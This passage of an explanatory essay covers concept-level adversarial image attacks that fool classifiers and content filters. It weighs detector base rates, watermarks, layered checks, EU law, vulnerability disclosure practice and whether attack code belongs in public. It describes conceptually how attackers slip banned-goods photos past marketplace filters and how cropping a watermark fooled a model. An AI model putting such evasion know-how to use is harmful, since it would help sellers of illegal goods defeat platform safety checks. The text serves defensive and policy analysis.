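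Even a good detector has trouble when attacks are rare. Take an invented platform that receives a million ordinary uploads and 100 attack images. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. With recall $r$, false-alarm rate $f$, $a$ attack images and $n$ ordinary ones, the share of flagged images that are attacks is

$$\frac{ra}{ra+fn}=\frac{90}{90+10{,}000}\approx 0.9\%.$$

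The detector flags about 10,000 innocent images to catch 90 attacks. The measured detectors from Yu and colleagues' test would do worse on the same uploads:

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 100 | Innocent images flagged, of a million | Flagged images per attack caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 90 | 10,000 | 112 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60 | 15,700 | 263 |
| Average of ten visual detectors | 28 | 116,000 | about 4,200 |

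How bad this is depends on what the platform does with flagged images. If it blocks them automatically, 10,000 honest users in the invented example lose a picture. If a moderator spends ten seconds on each, checking them all takes about 28 hours, which a large company could easily manage.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one in 11,000, for half of the flagged images to be attacks. Yu and colleagues' 638 photographs are far too few to show that a detector has a rate that low. A detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true rate of almost 0.5%.

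The example also assumes that the ordinary uploads are all real photographs, but honest sellers use generators too, for example to show a lamp in a living room or a coat on a model. If 5% of the ordinary uploads were generated, the same detector would correctly flag 45,000 of them and wrongly flag 9,500 real photographs. None of these pictures would break a rule against selling weapons. A platform could ban generated product pictures, but a seller could still photograph a real knife from a misleading angle, and a detector working correctly would not flag that photograph.

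### Marks of origin

A platform can look for a mark that the generator's maker added to a picture, instead of guessing where the picture came from. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of generators to mark their output in a form that software can read. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and a voluntary code of practice covers the marking, according to the law firm COBALT. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

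A reliable mark would largely prevent false alarms for pictures that carry one. But a missing mark proves little, because somebody who runs their own copy of a generator may produce unmarked pictures, and copying or cropping an image can remove its mark. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol rejected one picture because of the visible watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, then accepted the same picture as plausible news footage after they cropped the watermark out. For twelve posts that lost both a sign of AI generation and the text describing the scene, the general-purpose models' detection rate fell by an average of 45 percentage points.

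Marks are therefore most useful against careless users. A concept-level attacker already has to tune a generator and is unlikely to use one that marks its output.

### Combining checks

Zhang and colleagues expect a combination of methods to reduce the threat significantly. The benefit depends on whether the methods fail on the same pictures. Suppose that a classifier misses 90% of attack images, a detector misses 20% and a second classifier misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is

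$$0.9\times0.2\times0.3=5.4\%.$$

If their errors overlap as much as possible, every picture that fools the detector also fools the other two, and 20% get through. That is the maximum, because the detector alone stops the other 80%. An attacker would need about 19 independent tries on average in the first case and five in the second, so the overlap also affects how well a query limit works.

In Yu and colleagues' results, all ten visual detectors missed the same 94 of 600 AI images, about four times the 23 or so expected if their errors were independent. Running ten similar detectors therefore provides much less protection than multiplying their error rates suggests.

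Detectors of different kinds can share fewer errors. Gemini-3.8-Flash, a general-purpose model, missed 240 of the images, and B-Free, a visual detector, caught 79 of those. Both missed 26.8% of the images, close to the 25.5% expected if their errors were independent. Gemini can flag scenes that make no sense, while B-Free responds to traces in the pixels. But 16% of the AI images fooled at least three-quarters of the detectors in every family, so some images are hard for nearly all current methods to detect.

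Checks tend to fail together if they were trained on the same photographs or started from the same pretrained network. Damage to the picture before it reaches them can also affect them all. For example, if a platform shrinks every upload to save storage, it may erase the fine traces that several detectors need. For cameras, Zhang and colleagues suggest running one classifier at several sizes or thresholds, but this probably leaves much of the overlap in place.

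An attacker who can inspect all the checks can look for pictures that pass every one, and miss rates measured on ordinary attack images don't apply to those pictures. Finding them is harder if the checks use different kinds of evidence. Changing the picture can't defeat checks that rely on the listing's text, the seller's history or reports from buyers.

More checks also produce more false alarms if any one of them can flag a picture on its own. B-Free and Gemini together would flag between 31,300 and 47,000 of a million real photographs. Adding a visual detector to a general-purpose model improved the balance between catching AI images and accepting photographs in only 35 of the 80 pairs. The platform can instead require two checks to agree before it acts, but then it misses every attack that fools either one.

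### What the law requires

Under Article 15 of the AI Act, providers of "high-risk" AI systems (mainly the companies that develop them) must ensure that the systems resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article names adversarial examples and does not limit how far an input may differ from an existing picture, so its wording covers concept-level images.

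The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July, postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as biometrics and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law.

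Even then, Article 15 won't cover several of the classifiers this attack might threaten. The list of high-risk fields leaves out filters for marketplace listings and systems that only confirm that people are who they say they are, which include many remote identity checks. Cars and airport security equipment come under their own laws, though EU lawmakers have to take the Act's requirements into account when they add AI rules to those laws. The Act excludes purely military systems. Article 15 does cover systems that identify people in a crowd, as well as many medical devices.

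The Act doesn't specify which attacks providers with this duty must test or how many may succeed. It requires protection appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and leaves the details to technical standards. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the parts of the Act the standard covers. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, cites the need to finish these standards as one reason for the delay.

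A testing standard that covered only small pixel changes could approve a classifier like the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which the concept-level attack fooled 94% of the time. Tests for changes of viewpoint, pose and background would be harder to standardise, because someone has to decide which pictures still show the same object. Searching over viewpoints, as VIAT does, is a practical place to start, because the defender knows what each object is and can repeat the test on objects the network has never seen.

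## How are such attacks disclosed, and should the code be public?

Zhang and colleagues published the code for the concept-level attack along with their paper, so a marketplace that screens listings could not learn of the attack before people trying to sell knives there could. Elsewhere in computer security, researchers usually warn the company whose product has the flaw and give it time to prepare a fix before they publish. That practice doesn't fit a weakness shared by most image classifiers, because no single company is responsible for the weakness and it has no fix.

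### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a person who finds a security flaw tells those who can fix it and waits an agreed time before telling the public. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) divides the process into six stages. Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in a web server. They report it to the software's maker or to a coordinator, who checks the report and ranks the flaw's severity. Analysts then trace the cause and prepare a fix. The coordinator brings in any other companies whose products contain the same flaw. When the fix is ready or the agreed time runs out, the parties publish a description of the flaw and what to do about it. Finally, everyone who runs the server installs the fix.

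The last stage relies on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a shared catalogue led by MITRE that assigns numbers to flaws in products. If a scan finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, a simple lookup shows that it has flaw CVE-2017-9788 and needs an update. The person who installs the update doesn't have to understand the flaw. By August 2020 the catalogue had about 140,000 entries.

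The agreed time before publication, often 90 days, gives the maker a head start on attackers and lets the finder publish afterwards even if the maker has done nothing. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that the procedure also demonstrates the finder's good faith, which helps to avoid legal conflict.

### A flaw with no owner and no patch

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles vulnerability reports, published a note about a flaw in machine learning itself. It warned that anyone who can influence the input to a classifier trained by gradient descent can force it to misclassify. Neural networks are usually trained this way, by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce the loss. The attacks known at the time took between seconds and weeks to compute on ordinary hardware.

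The note also has a formal version. Given a picture $x$ that the trained network $f$ labels $y$, an attacker can find another picture $x'$ with

$$\|x'-x\| < \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y' \neq y,$$

where $\epsilon$ is "some arbitrary" small distance. This can't be true of every distance. Suppose that the score for $y$ leads all the others by $m$, and that no score can change by more than $K$ per unit of distance. The lead then shrinks by at most $2K\|x'-x\|$, so every picture closer than $m/2K$ keeps the label $y$. The definition makes sense only for a distance that is larger than this but still too small for people to notice. Concept-level images lie much further away, so CERT/CC's informal warning covers them but its formal definition doesn't.

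CERT/CC notified no vendors because its note didn't describe a flaw in any specific product. It knew of no specific practical solution and recommended adversarial training and ordinary layers of security. Standard adversarial training barely slows the concept-level attack, so operators who followed this advice would depend mainly on the ordinary layers.

Three of the note's four writers then worked with Galyardt on the paper by Spring and colleagues, which explores what would happen if such a flaw received a CVE number. The nearest precedent is a broken cryptographic algorithm such as MD5, which computes short fingerprints of files. MD5 has a CVE number because attackers can produce two files with the same fingerprint. Gradient descent differs from MD5 in that nobody owns it, whereas a standards body publishes MD5's specification. Users of MD5 can also switch to a sound algorithm, but Spring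 and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent.

A coordinator also wouldn't know which vendors to notify, because no list shows which products use which algorithm, and companies often keep this secret. A CVE number could even cause trouble, because many organisations have a policy of promptly fixing every flaw that has one. They would all break that policy, since there would be no patch to install. Several analysts at CERT/CC therefore preferred to treat the problem as a general type of weakness. MITRE's separate list of weakness types already includes recognition systems that handle adversarial changes badly.

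Rating the flaw's severity is also difficult. The standard severity score runs from 0 to 10 and assumes a reasonable worst case. For gradient descent, that could be a car crash, so Spring and colleagues arrived at the maximum of 10.0, though they doubted that this was sensible. The same formula gives 5.3, a medium severity, for a marketplace filter if the attack is complex, requires an ordinary account, and corrupts only the filter's decisions. The score depends mostly on where the classifier is used, which someone who discovers a general attack can't know.

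Assigning vulnerability numbers to individual trained models would be more practical. Spring and colleagues give the example of a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from two widely available person detectors. A warning about those two models could give specific advice, such as adding infrared cameras, which a printed pattern can't easily fool. For the concept-level attack, a similar entry could name the published version of ResNet-50. But at least in 2020, an attacker who knew a trained model's defences could fool any such model, so every new model would need an entry that nobody could close.

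A company that controls its model can sometimes fix it. Spring and colleagues mention a flaw in Apple's Face ID, CVE-2019-8760, which Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple gave few details, so outsiders can't tell how general the improvement was. But disclosure needs one responsible company that can send a new model to its customers, and Apple could do that.

The two research communities also have different disclosure habits. Spring and colleagues describe adversarial machine learning as a field of "zero notification", where researchers usually publish without warning the algorithm's developers or users. They add that academics are under pressure to share results quickly, so it was unclear whether researchers would agree to delay publication.

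### Reporting a flaw against a stated purpose

Cattell and colleagues propose a procedure for reporting flaws in machine learning systems, called coordinated flaw disclosure. People expect a classifier to make some mistakes, so a report of one email that a spam filter missed is of little use to the filter's maker. Even thousands of missed emails may only mean that the filter needs more training data. The maker needs to know about any easy method for getting emails past the filter. A concept-level attack that worked on a marketplace's filter would be a method of this kind.

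They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The maker has to publish that intent and scope in a model card, which sets out what the system is for, how accurate it should be, and which weaknesses the maker doesn't intend to fix or can't fix in the next year.

Suppose a marketplace states in its model card that its filter catches 95% of knife photographs. A researcher submits concept-level adversarial images that the filter missed, along with its output for each. The marketplace checks the evidence and decides whether it contradicts the card. If it rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data that the marketplace won't show the researcher. If the report is accepted, the marketplace keeps the images and tests later versions of the filter on them.

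The marketplace would have good reason to reject this report, because the researcher chose pictures that fool the filter. Such a biased sample is little evidence of whether the filter catches 95% of ordinary photographs. If the card guarantees only an average error rate, the panel has no grounds to accept an attack, however well it works. This procedure would help only if the card also guaranteed something about pictures that an adversary chooses.

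The maker can also declare these attacks out of scope. In one of Cattell and colleagues' sample entries, an image model's card lists adversarial examples measured by straight-line distance as a known weakness and advises against sensitive uses. Concept-level images don't fit that description, but a maker could just as easily exclude all adversarial inputs. Such an exclusion at least warns customers, though the warning helps only those who read the card and can choose another model.

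Testing a retrained filter on the old pictures could be misleading, because it may catch those and miss new ones. New pictures would make a better test, but it takes many of them to show that an attack rarely works. If a filter catches all of $n$ independent pictures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the attack's success rate is below about $3/n$. With 100 pictures, the true rate could still be 3%, and a seller would need about 33 tries on average to get a picture past the filter. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 pictures. At 75 seconds each, one data-centre chip can make them in about 63 hours, which a large platform could easily afford.

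The procedure also handles only one system at a time, so someone who finds a weakness in a thousand filters would have to file a thousand reports, each with evidence from that filter. Cattell and colleagues planned to test their procedure at DEF CON, a hacking conference, in 2024.

### Where to report, and who has to

By 2024, Google and Microsoft were paying outsiders to report certain flaws in their AI products. People could also record problems in public databases, including MITRE's ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. Cattell and colleagues note, however, that these databases don't coordinate disclosure or give the makers of AI products a way to reply. They are useful for warning the public about a type of attack, but not for getting a particular company to fix its filter.

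The CVE catalogue included few machine-learning flaws. Cattell and colleagues cite one in a product from Proofpoint, an email security company. An attacker could build a copy of the product's model by collecting enough examples and the scores the product gave them. The remedy was to limit the information the product returned, which Proofpoint controlled and could change without building a better model. This remedy is also relevant to image filters, because hiding scores weakens query attacks.

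Legal duties fall mainly on organisations that receive reports, not on researchers who find flaws. In the US, civilian government agencies and many federal contractors must have a disclosure policy. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to adopt coordinated disclosure. As passed in 2024, it also requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must give a first warning within 24 hours.

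That duty doesn't fit this attack well. Nobody is known to have used a concept-level attack against a product, and the Act leaves cars and most medical devices to separate laws. A marketplace that runs its own filter isn't selling it as a product. A company that sells moderation software could have to report an attack on it, but only after learning that someone was using one.

### What three teams did

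Zhang and colleagues released everything needed to repeat their work, including the scripts that prepare the pictures, tune the generator and run the attack, and the full set of adversarial images. In their ethics statement, they say they released the code and data "strictly for research purposes" and strongly discourage harmful use. They don't report warning any vendor or attacking any deployed product.

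Their victim models were public research classifiers such as ResNet-50, so no company's service was directly at fault. This makes the lack of notice easier to defend. But they also describe a seller who gets banned goods past a marketplace's filter, so they knew what kind of company would want to hear about the attack. A short advisory to large marketplaces and moderation providers would have taken little effort. It could have recommended hiding scores, limiting repeated attempts and using several kinds of check, without including any code.

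The public announcement could not replace such an advisory. GenAI Hub presents the attack as a stress test and doesn't mention misuse. The attack uses a generative model to trick a classifier, but GenAI Hub says that it tricks generative models. A platform's security team that read only the announcement might therefore conclude that its image filter was unaffected.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences against adversarial examples, all published at leading machine-learning conferences. Before submitting the paper, they contacted the researchers behind each defence and offered to share code or adversarial examples so that those researchers could check the results. Twelve of the 13 teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues then released the code for every attack.

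Notifying the defenders was easier than warning the operators of image filters, because each defence had named authors with published contact details. The notice also had a different purpose, which was to let the defenders check the paper's claims and correct their own. It didn't protect any users, and Tramèr and colleagues don't report that anyone repaired a defence before publication.

The security company McAfee followed the usual procedure for a flaw in a product, which is to tell the vendors first. Its researchers altered a speed limit sign with electrical tape, and the camera in a 2016 Tesla read 85 mph instead of 35. The car began to accelerate, and the researcher at the wheel slowed it safely. McAfee informed Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye, which made the camera, on 3 October, promising to wait 90 days before publishing. When Fortune (2020) reported the findings on 19 February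 2020, Tesla had known for 145 days and Mobileye for 139.

Both companies thanked McAfee, but neither planned to fix the existing cars. Tesla told McAfee that it wouldn't fix the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and McAfee didn't find the same weakness in Mobileye's latest camera. Drivers of newer cars therefore had some protection, but not because of the 90-day disclosure period. The only benefit to owners of the older cars was knowing that they shouldn't rely on the feature.

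Mobileye also disputed that this was an attack, since a person could misread the altered sign as 85 too. It took a similar position when a team at Ben-Gurion University used a drone to project fake road signs. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* reports that Mobileye didn't count this as "spoofing", which it defined by how a human would interpret the input. A vendor could hardly raise this objection to a concept-level image, because people recognise the object and only the classifier gets it wrong. The vendor could still call the misclassification an ordinary error, which is why Cattell and colleagues want an independent panel to settle such disputes.

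| Team | What they attacked | Whom they report warning | Response | Could the recipients fix it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Public research classifiers | Nobody | None | No single owner |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 research defences | The researchers behind each one | 12 acknowledged the attacks, one didn't reply | They could correct their claims |
| McAfee | A camera in 2016 Teslas | Tesla and Mobileye | Thanks, but no plan to fix existing cars | Mobileye said newer cameras handled the problem |

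Conference rules partly explain the difference between the fields. ICLR accepted Zhang and colleagues' paper with an ethics statement that mentions no warning to vendors, so it evidently doesn't require one for an attack like this. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, was stricter in its 2024 call for papers. It expected anyone who had found a weakness in a deployed system to explain what they were doing about it, and considered 45 to 90 days' notice before publication reasonable. But even this rule might not have applied to an attack tested only on research classifiers, though such an attack can pose a small threat to many companies.

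### The arguments over releasing code

Supporters of open release argue that defenders can't prepare for an attack they can't run. Tramèr and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They examined 13 defences, and nearly all the teams that developed them had tested their own defence with attacks designed to overcome it, but these tests were too weak. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this was partly because earlier papers showed only the final successful attack, not how its inventors found it or what else they tried. They therefore published their whole reasoning, including their early hypotheses.

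Public criticism also seems to change how researchers work. The share of new defences that their inventors tested against attacks designed to break them rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this rise to community efforts and guidelines. Without working code for the concept-level attack, each team that proposed a defence would have to rebuild the attack, and a team that built a weak version might wrongly conclude that its defence worked.

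Published code alone doesn't ensure a good test. Tramèr and colleagues found that these attacks can't be automated, because they must be adjusted for each defence. If a platform runs the published code against a new filter and the filter makes no errors, that may only show that the unmodified attack fails. Open release therefore most helps people with the skill to adapt the code, including some attackers.

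Those who favour restraint point out that attackers can use code as soon as it is published, while fixes may take years or never arrive. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that one can't assume the same of AI research. The balance depends partly on whether good defences are possible and whether attackers would have discovered the method anyway.

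The McAfee case supports this concern. A patch for a web server can reach most users within weeks, but Tesla left a whole generation of cars unchanged. If the altered sign had been a practical way to cause crashes, publishing it would have put the owners of those cars at risk for years. But if McAfee had not published, those owners would have kept trusting a feature that a piece of tape could fool.

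Staged release is a compromise in which researchers might first warn the companies most at risk, then publish the theory and results, and release the code later or only to people they have vetted. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019, and a team that had found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing in 2023. In the second case, the team had one company to warn, and that company could change its service for every user at once.

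Holding back the code for the concept-level attack would only delay a capable attacker, who could rebuild it from the paper's equations and settings, and AI coding agents make that easier. Vetting people who ask for the code also takes work and tends to favour large companies and well-known laboratories. A small marketplace that rents its filter might get neither the code nor a warning about the attack.

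### Whether defenders can act on the knowledge

The dispute mostly comes down to what defenders can do once they know. Suppose that publication lets attackers start $G_a$ months earlier than they otherwise would, and brings a defence forward by $G_d$ months. Without a defence, the attack does harm $h$ per month, and the defence prevents a share $e$ of it. If attackers are active by the time the defence arrives, the change in total harm from publishing is

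$$\Delta = h\,(G_a - e\,G_d).$$

Publishing reduces harm if $e\,G_d > G_a$, that is, if the time defenders gain, discounted by how well the defence works, is longer than the time attackers gain. In the invented examples below, a negative number means that publishing prevents harm:

| Case | Share of harm prevented, $e$ | Attackers gain, $G_a$ | Defenders gain, $G_d$ | Change, in months of undefended harm |
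| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software flaw with a patch | 95% | 3 months | 12 months | −8.4 |
| Classifier with a partial defence | 30% | 3 months | 12 months | −0.6 |
| Classifier with a weak defence | 10% | 3 months | 12 months | +1.8 |
| Weak defence, but attackers would soon have found the method | 10% | 1 month | 12 months | −0.2 |

Advance warning has the same limitation. If researchers tell defenders $N$ months before they publish, and nothing leaks, defenders can deploy the defence $N$ months sooner, which prevents a further $ehN$ of harm. Three months' warning prevents the equivalent of 2.85 months of undefended harm for a software flaw with a good patch, but only 0.3 months for a classifier with a weak defence. Whether researchers wait 90 days therefore matters much less than whether defenders can do anything useful in that time.

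The formula treats $e$ as fixed, which supporters of open release can fairly dispute. Researchers improve defences by testing them against attacks, so publication may raise $e$ over time. For example, Ruan and colleagues built VIAT, a training method that makes classifiers more robust to unusual viewpoints, on a published search for viewpoints that fool classifiers. But this benefit takes time, and nobody can promise it for a particular attack.

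For the concept-level attack, the answer depends on the kind of defender. Researchers can immediately run a first test without the code by putting the released images through purifiers and generated-image detectors, which Zhang and colleagues didn't do. They need the code to test a newly trained classifier or a defence that the attacker knows about, because both require new adversarial images.

Platforms can also take measures, mainly outside the classifier, such as hiding scores, limiting the number of rejected uploads and having people check doubtful listings. These measures don't require a solution to adversarial examples, and many platforms probably use some of them already. A platform needs only a clear description of the attack to adopt them. The code is useful for measuring whether the platform's filter is weak enough to justify their cost.

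A car maker can do little with a warning about this attack. Nobody has shown that it still works when printed or when seen through a car's camera, so engineers would have no failure to reproduce. The results on unusual viewpoints and printed patches are more useful to them.

How much attackers gain also depends on the target. The released code is unreliable against a private filter, and a seller can try blurring or rotating the photograph first. In the formula, $h$ includes only the harm beyond what these simpler methods already cause. That extra harm is probably small for most marketplaces, so publishing the code has little effect in either direction.

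Filters that run on customers' phones or inside other products are the exception, because someone who extracts the classifier could adapt the published code to it with little guesswork. The companies that ship these filters are also easier to identify than everyone who uses gradient descent. They can send out a new model, as Apple did with Face ID, or move the final decision to a server where they can limit attempts. Warning these companies in advance could help somewhat, and researchers could do so without delaying publication of the theory for long.

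On this evidence, Zhang and colleagues had reasonable grounds to publish the code, since it gives researchers a test they lack and gives most attackers little they can use. They had weaker grounds for not warning anyone. This judgement would change if a version worked against private filters using only their outputs, or came with settings tuned to a named service. Attackers could use such a version immediately, and there would be a specific company to warn. The developers should give that company time to respond, and could still publish the average results while withholding the images that fool the classifier.

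### What a research-only licence can prevent

Zhang and colleagues say that they chose licences that "encourage responsible use". They name a licence only for the DreamBooth photographs, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose, including commercially, if they give credit. If code is released under a standard open-source licence, a request to use it only for research has no legal force, because such a licence can't restrict what people use the software for. A research-only licence does forbid other uses.

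Even that would do little to stop a seller of illegal guns, who is already breaking more serious laws, can download the code anonymously, and leaves no sign of it in the finished picture. The copyright holder would have to discover the misuse, identify the seller and go to court. Copyright also protects only the code as written, so anyone may read the paper and write a new program that uses the same method.

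The licence is more useful against people who operate openly. If a registered company built the code into a paid service for evading filters, the copyright holder could sue. The copyright holder could also ask a hosting site to remove copies that break the terms. These steps would not remove every copy, but they would make the attack harder to find and less convenient for people with little technical skill.

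A research-only licence can also hinder defenders. A marketplace's lawyers may decide that testing its own filter to protect the business isn't research. Lawyers for a company that sells moderation software may decide the same, although such a company has more reason than most to run the attack. It also has more to lose from a lawsuit. A licence that explicitly allowed people to test any system they own or have permission to test, commercial or not, would remove this obstacle without giving the gun seller anything new.
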